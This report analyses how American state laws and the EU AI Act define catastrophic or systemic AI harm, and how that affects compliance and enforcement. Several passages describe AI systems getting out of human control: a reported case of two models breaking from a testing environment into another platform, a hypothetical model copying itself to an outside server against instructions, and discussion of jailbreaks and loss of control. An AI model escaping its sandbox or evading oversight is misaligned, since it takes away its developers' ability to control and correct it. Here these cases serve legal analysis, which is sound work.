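# How the breadth of statutory definitions of AI harm affects enforceability and compliance

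## What a legal definition of AI harm does

A legal definition of AI harm sets which injuries, or risks of injury, an AI statute covers. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all enacted one for the most capable general-purpose models, such as those that run ChatGPT or Claude. The three American states use nearly the same narrow wording. A "catastrophic risk" must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, and the model must cause the harm in one of a few listed ways. The EU's term, "systemic risk", is far broader and covers risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and society at large.

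A narrow definition should let companies know in advance what the law covers, but it may miss most of what goes wrong. A broad definition covers more harms but leaves more room for dispute over what counts. An early test came in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a testing environment (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). California said the event fell below the reporting threshold in its AI law. The state still sued in November, under general laws with much broader wording.

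### One definition, four jobs

Lawmakers use a legal definition of AI harm to set when other duties and powers apply, but the definition imposes no duties itself. In laws on advanced AI, it can determine which risks a developer must assess, which incidents the developer must report, when the state may sue, and what an employee may disclose with protection from retaliation.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, used the term "critical harm" for four purposes. The bill, which never took effect, defined the term as mass casualties or very large damage. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer would also have had to notify the state Attorney General within 72 hours of any incident that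 demonstrably increased the risk of such harm. The Attorney General could have sued a developer that released a model despite an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An employee with reasonable cause to believe that a model posed such a risk could have told the state, even if the employer had broken no law.

SB 53, which California enacted a year later, uses the term "catastrophic risk" for the same four purposes, but less directly. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy from an online archive of AI laws, a large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", and one of the four kinds of incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The Attorney General can sue a large developer under SB 53 for failing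 to publish a required document, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident or departing from its own framework, but not for a catastrophe itself. The definition therefore affects enforcement through these duties. For example, a company that doesn't report an event has not breached the reporting duty if the event is not a critical safety incident.

SB 53 defines its terms again in the Labor Code for whistleblowers, and these definitions are slightly wider. The reporting duty concerns frontier models, meaning those above a set amount of training computation, while the Labor Code version extends to any foundation model, the statute's term for a general-purpose model with broad training data. Tampering with or theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is a reportable incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury, whereas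 damage to property is enough for whistleblowing. SB 53 is therefore not simply narrow, since it uses definitions of two different breadths. However, these provisions protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

Illinois's definition does all four jobs, but New York's does only three because the New York law has no whistleblower protections. The law firm Davis Polk lists their absence among the notable differences from California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators removed them from an earlier version of the bill.

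### Five elements of breadth

Breadth, as used here, means how many events a definition covers. Five elements set it, and each has a counterpart in ordinary life.

- The severity threshold is the amount of harm an event must reach. If drivers must report a collision only when the damage passes $1,000, a scraped bumper never comes to the attention of the police.
- Pathways are the ways in which the harm must come about. A home insurance policy for fire, theft and burst pipes pays nothing when a tree falls through the roof, however large the bill.
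- The causal link is how closely the conduct must connect to the harm. A bar that served one of a driver's six drinks may have contributed to the crash without being the cause of it, and a rule has to settle whether contributing is enough.
- Stage is whether the harm must already have happened. A speeding law applies on an empty road, while a manslaughter law applies only after someone has died.
- Exclusions remove events that would otherwise qualify. A phone warranty covers a dead screen, except when the owner dropped the phone in the bath.

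A definition can be broad on one element and narrow on another. SB 1047 set a high severity threshold but left its list of pathways open by including "other grave harms" of comparable severity. SB 53 has a closed list of pathways, but its definition of catastrophic risk covers harm that has not happened and may never happen.

An event must also satisfy every element of the definition, so the strictest element excludes the most events. For example, SB 53 lists a cyberattack carried out by a model without meaningful human oversight as one pathway to catastrophic risk. Such an attack meets the definition only if there is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Adding more kinds of cyberattack to the list would change almost nothing while that threshold remained.

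### Which models and firms the law covers

People often confuse a law's definition of harm, which sets out which events qualify, with its definition of scope, which determines who has duties.

The three states also define scope the same way. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. SB 1047 used the same computing threshold but added a training cost above $100 million and had no revenue test. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that the EU's computing threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and estimates that SB 53 covers roughly five to eight companies.

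A statute's scope affects enforcement independently of how it defines harm. Under California's SB 53, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones face a civil penalty for failing to do so. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue, for example, must report an incident but faces no fine under the law if it fails to do so.

Governor Gavin Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 show how easily the two definitions can be confused. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the key to the debate was whether to base the threshold for regulation on a model's cost and computation or on the system's actual risks. He objected that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, and that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. These objections concern scope, and the message doesn't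 criticise the wording of "critical harm", so the veto is weak evidence that the harm definition was too broad. A California State Assembly committee analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor", but this refers to the bill's light-touch reliance on transparency, which concerns developers' duties rather than the definition of harm.

SB 53 also requires regular review of the definitions that determine which companies it covers, but not of its definition of "catastrophic risk". By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that it meets them, how complex that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. New York and Illinois require a broader review. Their agencies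 must publish annual reports, from 2028 and 2029 respectively, with any recommended updates to the acts as a whole.

### The instruments and their status in December 2026

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU's regime gives its regulator considerably more power.

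- SB 1047 (California) passed the legislature in August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The Attorney General would have enforced it. The maximum civil penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained from scratch, which had to cost over $100 million to come within the bill, that put the first ceiling above $10 million.
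- SB 53 (California) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm memo Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which stop at $1 million per violation.
- The RAISE Act (New York) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives incident reports within 72 hours and can make rules. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.
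- SB 315 (Illinois) also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and many of its duties begin only in 2028, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sends incident reports to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, again within 72 hours. Its penalties match New York's. Unlike the other two states, Illinois will require a yearly independent audit.
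- The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also demand documents, evaluate models and order corrective measures.
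- The Code of Practice (EU, 2025) is a voluntary code that providers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and the European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The record is therefore short, with eleven months in California, four months of enforcement in Europe, and none yet in New York or Illinois.

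Differences in penalties complicate any comparison between the EU and California. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum EU fine is €300 million, hundreds of times California's cap for a single violation. If such a company takes its European duties more seriously than its Californian ones, the size of the fine may explain the difference better than the breadth of the definition.

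### Four questions to put to the evidence

The wording makes the duty clearer if a company and a regulator, looking at the same facts separately, would agree on whether the duty applies, and could agree in time to act. In Illinois, the 72-hour period starts when a developer has facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A dollar threshold is exact, but if nobody can estimate the damage for months, nobody can tell when the period started. Even a clear reporting duty will generate very little evidence if no event ever triggers it. This would limit the usefulness of SB 53, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes as a way of generating evidence about AI risks for later policy.

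Evaluations are tests that developers and outside experts run to find out what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Better evaluations measure the harm that the statute defines, can be repeated by outsiders, and can change a decision about release. SB 1047 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, whereas SB 53's public reports need only summarise the assessments and their results. The number of tests is a poor measure of quality, because a broad definition might produce many shallow tests, while a narrow one might produce careful work on two or three dangers and nothing on the rest.

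More litigation here means more court cases that depend on what a definition covers or whether it is too vague to enforce. A low count would partly reflect who is allowed to bring a case, because New York and Illinois create no private right to sue under their acts, and in California only the Attorney General can recover the penalties. Disputes can also arise under other laws, since all three acts leave duties under those laws intact. California's November suit could mean that a narrow definition pushes litigation into general statutes, or that the gap mattered less than it seemed because those statutes filled it. A lawsuit may even make a duty clearer if the court settles the meaning of a doubtful term.

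Evasion is a change in conduct that frees a company from a duty without reducing the danger. Brookings reports that some observers worry a developer might hold a training run just under 10^26 operations or arrange its business to stay below $500 million in revenue. A developer might also rewrite its own framework to leave less to breach. Legislators anticipated some of this. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates, and SB 1047 would have let courts look past a corporate structure designed to avoid liability. But a company that stays silent about an event plainly outside the definition is complying with the law, even if the result is unsatisfying. The hard cases arise when only the company has the facts that determine whether an event meets the definition.

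## The American catastrophic-harm definitions, element by element

American lawmakers have defined catastrophic AI harm in five texts since 2024, but the texts contain only three different definitions. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, and the RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025 define "critical harm" differently. California's SB 53, the amended RAISE Act of March 2026 and Illinois's SB 315 share a definition of "catastrophic risk" almost word for word. A company therefore faces nearly the same definition of harm in all three states, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state AI laws.

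### The three definitions compared

In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear.

| Element | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 (since replaced) | SB 53, RAISE Act as amended in March 2026, Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity threshold | "Mass casualties", with no number, or at least $500 million in damage (casualties only for CBRN weapons) | Death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident |
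| Pathways | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model under limited human oversight; other grave harms of comparable severity | CBRN weapons; crimes by a model acting with no meaningful human intervention | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model with no meaningful human oversight; evading the control of the developer or user |
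| Causal link | The model caused or materially enabled the harm | The developer's use, storage or release of the model caused or materially enabled the harm, with a stricter test if another person inflicted it | The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model will materially contribute to the harm |
| Stage | Harm done, though some duties cover an unreasonable risk of it | Harm done, though some duties cover an unreasonable risk of it | A foreseeable and material risk of harm |
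| Exclusions | Publicly accessible information; harm through other software that the model did not materially help; harm unconnected to the developer's acts | No list | Publicly accessible information; lawful federal activity; harm through other software to which the model did not materially contribute; lost equity value |

SB 53 is broader than the two earlier definitions on some elements and narrower on others. Its casualty threshold of 51 people is about half that in the June text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). It also adds a pathway that neither earlier definition had, a model evading control. But its dollar threshold is twice that of SB 1047, and it names only murder, assault, extortion and theft, alongside cyberattacks, while both earlier texts covered any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. If a model acting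 alone set fire to $2 billion worth of empty buildings, it would commit the equivalent of arson, which is not on SB 53's list.

SB 53 also leaves out most hacking by people. SB 1047 covered a model that gave "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Under SB 53, the model must carry out the attack itself, with no meaningful human oversight. The cyberattack provision would therefore not cover a criminal gang that used a model for expert advice and did $5 billion in damage.

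SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough to meet its threshold. It doesn't combine casualties with property damage, so an attack that seriously injured 40 people and destroyed $900 million in property would meet neither test. SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar figure for inflation every year, while the later texts fix theirs at $1 billion. At 3 percent inflation, $1 billion in ten years would be worth about $744 million in today's money, so the later definitions will slowly become broader.

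Some accounts of the New York law describe a definition that no longer applies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, the law firm's summary of the December 2025 signing, contrasts "100+ deaths" in New York with "50+ deaths" in California. It notes that amendments were coming, but it pairs the old definition with the new, lower penalties. The amending bill, S8828, repealed the article containing the old definition and adopted California's definition instead. The firm's 2026 account, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, uses the new terms.

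### A number and a pathway together

Under SB 53, an event must both reach the casualty or dollar threshold and come about through a listed pathway. The definition requires the deaths or damage to arise from a single incident "involving a frontier model doing any of the following", followed by the three pathways. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), another law firm's alert, reproduces the definition in that form.

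Several published summaries describe these definitions inaccurately or incompletely. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents the casualty and dollar figures as the first of four alternatives, alongside the three pathways of weapons assistance, unsupervised crime and evading control. *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, treats the June 2025 RAISE Act the same way. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), gives the full definition correctly, but its opening synopsis mentions only the deaths and damage, not the pathways. Goodwin introduces the pathways with "includes scenarios such as", which makes a closed list look like a set of examples.

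Suppose a model in a company's laboratory copies itself to an outside server against instructions. Engineers delete the copy within an hour, and the cleanup costs $30,000. The incident is a catastrophic risk on the Future of Privacy Forum's list because the model evaded its developer's control. Under the statute, it is a catastrophic risk only if the escape carried a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

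A reader of the committee's synopsis could also make the opposite mistake and expect SB 53 to cover harm that it excludes. Suppose a hospital network uses a frontier model to calculate drug doses, clinicians approve them, and one faulty update leads to 200 deaths. SB 53 does not cover these deaths because they involve no weapon and no evasion of control, and clinicians supervised the doses. Even without supervision, an innocent dosing error would not amount to murder or assault if a human had made it.

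### What the state would have to show

SB 53 does not define any of its five most important phrases. AGORA's copy includes an instruction to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which should help the state in a close case. In New York, the new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the law (New York State Senate, 2026), and those rules might explain the same phrases. California's act gives no agency a comparable general power, so identical words could come to mean different things in the two states.

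**"Foreseeable and material."** In negligence law, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position would have anticipated harm of that general kind. To prove foreseeability, the state could use the developer's own test results, earlier incidents or published research. "Material" ordinarily means important enough to affect a decision, but SB 53 sets no probability threshold and leaves open whether materiality depends on likelihood alone or also on severity. The answer matters for a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone release a weapon that kills 10,000 people. The chance is small, but the expected toll is ten deaths a year.

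The main prohibitions in SB 1047 and the June RAISE Act instead used the test of an "unreasonable" risk of critical harm, under which a court could weigh a model's benefits and the developer's precautions against the danger. A risk can be material even when everybody agrees it is worth taking. That lower bar makes some sense in SB 53, under which a developer must disclose and manage catastrophic risk but may still release the model.

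Under the **"materially contribute"** element, the state would have to show that the developer contributed to the harm by developing, storing, using or deploying the model. Storage matters because a thief could steal a poorly secured model and use it to make a weapon. The developer's conduct need not be the only cause or even the main one. "Materially" presumably excludes trivial help, such as a model correcting the spelling in an attacker's notes.

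The June RAISE Act set three further conditions when another person inflicted the harm. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor, the person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and the developer had to have been reasonably able to prevent or mitigate that conduct through a different design, security measures or safety protocols. The Future of Privacy Forum is right that SB 53 is broader because it lacks these limits. But the Forum reverses the last condition, reporting that the harm must be one that could not reasonably have been prevented.

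**"Single incident"** could mean one attack or a whole campaign. Suppose a model interferes with water plants in 12 cities over three weeks and seriously injures six people in each. The campaign passes the threshold if the attacks count as one incident, with 72 injuries, but falls far short if each city counts as a separate incident. A state arguing for one incident would probably point to a common plan or a continuous run of the same model. SB 1047 avoided much of this difficulty for critical infrastructure by expressly including a "series of cyberattacks".

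The condition that there be **"no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"** applies only to cyberattacks and the four named crimes, not to weapons assistance or evading control. The state would have to rule out all three kinds of human involvement. SB 1047 required only that oversight be "limited", which would have been much easier to prove. If an employee approves 4,000 of a model's actions in an eight-hour day, or one about every seven seconds, few people would deny that the oversight is limited. It is harder to decide whether it is meaningful, and the developer could at least point to a person who had the power to stop the model.

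The same pathway requires a court to imagine that a human had done what the model did. Theft and murder depend partly on what the person intended or knew, so the court would have to infer a state of mind from the conduct. For example, a model's transfer of money to the wrong account could be theft or a mistake.

**"Evading the control."** At a minimum, the developer or user must have set some limit that the model got around, so a crash or a wrong answer would not normally count. Jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, are harder to classify. The model has escaped the developer's restrictions, but only by obeying the user, so one could say that the user did the evading. The words "developer or user" also make the opposite case hard to classify, because a model that refuses a user's dangerous order is outside the user's control but may be behaving exactly as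 its developer intended.

### What the exclusions remove

The exclusion for public information covers risks from model output that the public could find in much the same form somewhere other than a foundation model. If a model repeats a recipe from a published textbook, the resulting risk doesn't count. If the model gathers scattered details from 40 papers and turns them into a working plan, the developer will struggle to show that the same plan was already available in a similar form. Advice on why a particular experiment failed may have no public equivalent.

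SB 1047 had a similar exclusion, but it applied only if an ordinary person could reasonably have found the information. SB 53 drops that condition, so publication in a specialist journal may be enough. But SB 53's exclusion is narrower in another respect, because it rules out all foundation models as alternative sources, while SB 1047 ruled out only the largest models. Under SB 53, a developer therefore cannot argue that a smaller foundation model would have given the same answer.

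SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which neither earlier definition did. If the armed forces lawfully used a model in an operation that killed 60 people, SB 53 would not treat the risk as catastrophic. The exclusion does not cover state or foreign governments. Because it covers only lawful activity, a dispute over whether the operation was legal could become a dispute over whether the definition applies.

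The definition excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. An example would be attackers using a frontier model only to translate the menus of a hacking tool that does all the damage. This clause may exclude very little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution, but it makes clear that a model's involvement alone is not enough.

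All three acts provide that lost equity value doesn't count as damage to property. The Illinois act, for instance, puts this provision in the section on penalties instead of the definition, so a reader of the definition alone would miss it. Without the provision, a fall in share value could count, because the acts define property to include intangible property. A 1 percent fall in the share price of a company worth $200 billion wipes out $2 billion, twice the threshold, and a minor security breach can cause a fall of that size. The provision mentions only equity, so it doesn't settle whether lost revenue or the cost of having systems offline counts as damage to property. The June RAISE Act was probably broader on this point, since it counted damages to "rights in money or property".

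### Four invented events

The following events show how the three definitions differ in practice. Each event has already happened. For SB 53, we assume that the developer could have foreseen the event, that the risk was material and that no exclusion applies.

In the first scenario, a man follows expert-level instructions from a model to make a chemical weapon and releases it in a railway station, seriously injuring 60 people but killing no one. SB 53 covers the event because more than 50 people were seriously injured, but the June RAISE Act does not because its threshold is 100. The answer under SB 1047 is uncertain, since the bill never defined "mass casualties". The severity threshold decides all three results. The result under SB 53 could also change, because it doesn't define "serious injury". If ten of the victims only needed a night under observation, a court might count 50 serious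 injuries, which is one short of the minimum.

In the second scenario, a model acting without supervision attacks the control systems of an electricity grid and causes $600 million in damage, with no injuries. SB 1047 covers the attack because the loss is above $500 million and a grid is critical infrastructure. The June RAISE Act and SB 53 do not, only because their threshold is $1 billion. SB 1047 would eventually have stopped covering an attack of this size, because its threshold was to be adjusted each year for inflation. At 3 percent inflation, the seventh adjustment, in January 2032, would have raised it to about $615 million.

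In the next case, human thieves copy a model's weights from its developer's servers, and nobody is hurt. None of the three definitions covers the theft itself, because the pathway element excludes harm that people committed while the model did nothing. The severity threshold might not exclude the theft, since the weights could well be worth more than $1 billion. SB 1047's category of "other grave harms" would not cover the theft, because it concerns public safety and security, not a company's commercial loss.

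The theft could still matter under each law. SB 1047 and the June RAISE Act also defined safety incidents, which included the theft of model weights if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53's incident definition excludes a theft that injures nobody, but its definition of catastrophic risk covers harm that hasn't happened yet, so a developer might have to treat the thieves' possible use of the model to build a weapon as a catastrophic risk.

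In the final example, a model acting alone defrauds 100,000 people of $20,000 each, or $2 billion in total. SB 1047 and the June RAISE Act probably both cover this, because neither limits the damage to a single incident and fraud is a crime that requires intent. SB 53 also lists this conduct, as "theft by false pretense", but its $1 billion severity threshold applies to a single incident. If each fraud is a separate incident, each falls short of the threshold by a factor of 50,000. The losses would be twice the threshold if a court treated the frauds as one incident.

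SB 53 therefore covers only the chemical release, the June RAISE Act covers only the frauds, and SB 1047 covers the cyberattack, the frauds and perhaps the chemical release. These definitions cannot be simply ranked from narrow to broad. New York's 2026 amendment broadened its definition for a weapon that injures between 51 and 99 people and narrowed it for losses spread over many small crimes.

### Cause and foreseeability after the count

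A numerical threshold makes a definition precise only about what it counts. In the chemical attack, doctors can establish that 60 people suffered serious injuries, but not whether the model materially contributed. Suppose the attacker's plan had 20 steps and the model helped with three, including one he had failed to solve for months. The model helped with only 15 percent of the steps, but the attack might never have happened without it. SB 53 does not specify which of these facts matters more. New York's act expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor may be responsible, so this argument is likely to arise there.

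Foreseeability can be just as uncertain. Suppose the developer had tested the model on 80 volunteers before release. Two of the 40 who used it designed a workable weapon, compared with one of the 40 who did not. One extra success could easily be chance, so the developer could reasonably conclude that the test showed no added danger. The state could argue that any success by an amateur was a warning. A court could not use the eventual number of victims to decide which view was right at the time of release.

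The $600 million cyberattack is also hard to classify because SB 53 covers risks as well as completed harm. If the attack caused $50 million in damage every hour and engineers stopped it after 12 hours, another eight hours would have brought the damage to the $1 billion threshold. The actual loss is well below that, but there may still have been a foreseeable and material risk of exceeding it. To decide, a court would need to know how likely the engineers were to fail for another eight hours.

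## The EU AI Act's open definition of systemic risk

The EU AI Act's definition of "systemic risk" contains no figures, so the $600 million attack on an electricity grid would not have to meet a dollar threshold. The definition also does not list pathways to harm, so in principle any kind of large-scale harm could qualify. It is much stricter about cause. A risk must be "specific to" the abilities of the most advanced models, which excludes some harms that are already widespread.

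### Article 3(65), clause by clause

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in a single sentence. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) divides the definition into three requirements: the risk must be significant, specific to high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale.

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market, has to deal with dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. The definition of systemic risk also mentions "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", so harm already done counts too.

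A systemic risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from the models' reach or from harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to public security, or to society more broadly. The reference to the market is awkward because a serious harm may have no obvious economic effect. If a chatbot gave voters the wrong election date and 50,000 people missed the vote, the damage to democracy would be serious, but businesses might lose no money, and a strict reader could say that the market was unaffected. Hacker and colleagues prefer to read "market" as including the rights that EU law protects within it, partly because the definition lists fundamental rights among the sources of market impact. They concede that the wording isn't conclusive.

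The last requirement is that the risk can spread "at scale across the value chain". This chain runs from the model's provider, through the firms that build products on the model, to the people who use those products. If 300 recruitment services run on one model, a bias in the model can reach all 300, whereas a mistake in one service's own software would affect only that service.

SB 53 excludes the 200 deaths from the hospital network's faulty dosing update because they fit none of its pathways. The EU definition might not cover them either. They are clearly an effect on public health, but the fault would not spread down the value chain if the hospital wrote the update itself, and the risk might not be specific to the most advanced models if an older one would have made the same error.

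### The meaning of "specific to"

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues find at least three ways to read the requirement that a systemic risk be specific to these capabilities.

- The category of risk must be new. Older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation, so this reading would leave very little in the definition.
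- The level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models, even if older models pose some of the same danger.
- The risk need only come from an ability that advanced models have, including ordinary text generation. This reading would bring in large-scale discrimination and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but they conclude that the comparison of risk levels is the correct reading. That reading fits the Act's own definition of risk, and a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities. Commission guidelines also treat high-impact capabilities as specific to the most advanced models.

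Oddly, this definition can exclude widespread harms because older models cause them too. Suppose an older model gives an amateur a 2 in 10,000 chance of making a dangerous pathogen, and a new one raises the chance to 50 in 10,000. The new model's risk is systemic. Now suppose employers use each model to screen 20 million job applicants, and each unfairly rejects 5 percent of them, or a million people. That risk isn't systemic, because the new model is no worse than the old one. Hacker and colleagues give the real example of "nudification", or making fake nude pictures of real people, which image models well behind the frontier can do. The EU's Digital Services Act also uses the term "systemic risk", for large online platforms, but doesn't restrict it to the most advanced services.

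The definition also doesn't specify a baseline for the comparison. A provider and the Commission could agree on how dangerous a new model is and still disagree about whether the risk is systemic, if one compares it with last year's models and the other with models from three years ago.

### From a type of risk to a class of models

Only providers of models "with systemic risk" have the Act's heavier duties, so the term also determines the scope of those duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the text as of July 2026, a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model it judges equivalent.

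Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A company can check this figure quickly, but it may not show whether the model matches the most advanced ones, as the definition requires. A model trained in 2023 with 2 × 10^25 operations is still above the threshold, although its abilities are now far behind the best. A newer, more efficient model might equal the best with only 8 × 10^24 operations. The presumption wouldn't apply to it, so someone would have to establish its capabilities through benchmarks.

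Annex XIII gives the European Commission criteria for designating general-purpose models as posing systemic risk. They include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, and how many businesses and people use the model. The Commission says that autonomy and the use of tools can be decisive for the models behind AI agents. This flexibility lets the Commission designate a dangerous model that was trained with little computing power, but a provider that stays below the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations cannot be sure whether its model will be designated.

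On its face, Article 51 makes high-impact capabilities enough for classification. Hacker and colleagues argue that they are "necessary but not sufficient", and that a model must also pose a systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65). Otherwise, a model with near-perfect safeguards would count as systemically risky just for being among the most capable. The wording on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page supports the opposite view: a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities".

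Article 52 supports Hacker and colleagues. It lets a provider argue that its model, despite having high-impact capabilities, "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks. That argument would be pointless if high-impact capabilities were always sufficient to establish systemic risk. But the provider has to make the case, and only exceptional models can succeed, so in practice these capabilities are nearly sufficient.

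Hacker and colleagues call the drafting confusing because it uses one concept both to describe a danger and to select the companies that must deal with it. This also creates what they call a moving target, because an older model may no longer match the most advanced ones when a better model appears, even though its risks have not changed. They propose an open definition of systemic risk and a separate, explicit threshold for the models covered. Lawmakers could then defend the threshold on practical grounds, such as sparing small firms, without implying that other models are safe. SB 53 already works roughly this way, since its computing and revenue tests are separate from its definition of catastrophic risk.

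### How the Code of Practice fills in the term

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate such risks, but it doesn't list them. For companies that sign it, the Code of Practice largely specifies which risks to address. Hacker and colleagues report considerable tension during the negotiations over whether the Code should concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to harms such as discrimination. The negotiators eventually reached a compromise.

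1. Every signatory must assess four risks. These are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.
2. The signatory must then look for others. It starts from five broad types of risk, which are those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It checks each candidate against the requirements of Article 3(65) and considers further characteristics, such as how quickly the harm would develop and how hard it would be to reverse.
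3. For each risk that it identifies, the signatory writes scenarios, gathers evidence, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. The signatory decides what level of risk is acceptable, using criteria that it has set and justified in its own safety framework. For the four mandatory risks, these criteria must include measurable tiers of capability, and the signatory must allow a safety margin.
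5. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory has to reduce it further, or restrict, delay or withdraw the model.

The mandatory list overlaps heavily with SB 53's pathways but is wider. SB 53 does not cover manipulation, or a criminal gang's use of a model for expert advice on a cyberattack. The Code's cyber offence category covers both attacks by a model and help for human attackers.

Companies get far less guidance on how to search for other risks. Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers or the AI Office will use this search to address discrimination, hallucinations or environmental damage, because the Code clearly focuses on the four listed risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the duty more broadly, listing "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four. A signatory that studied only those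 four would be following the Code's emphasis, but perhaps not the Commission's view of the law.

Two signatories could run the same test, get the same score and reach opposite decisions about release, and both could comply with the Code if they had justified their acceptance criteria in advance. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, complains that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

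### Who signed, and who objected

Signing was voluntary, so companies' decisions are some evidence of how they saw the Code's demands. Microsoft and IBM were among the signatories in 2025. Meta refused that July, and Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the Code introduced "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and included measures that went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the copyright provisions as overreach. Google signed in full but warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe.

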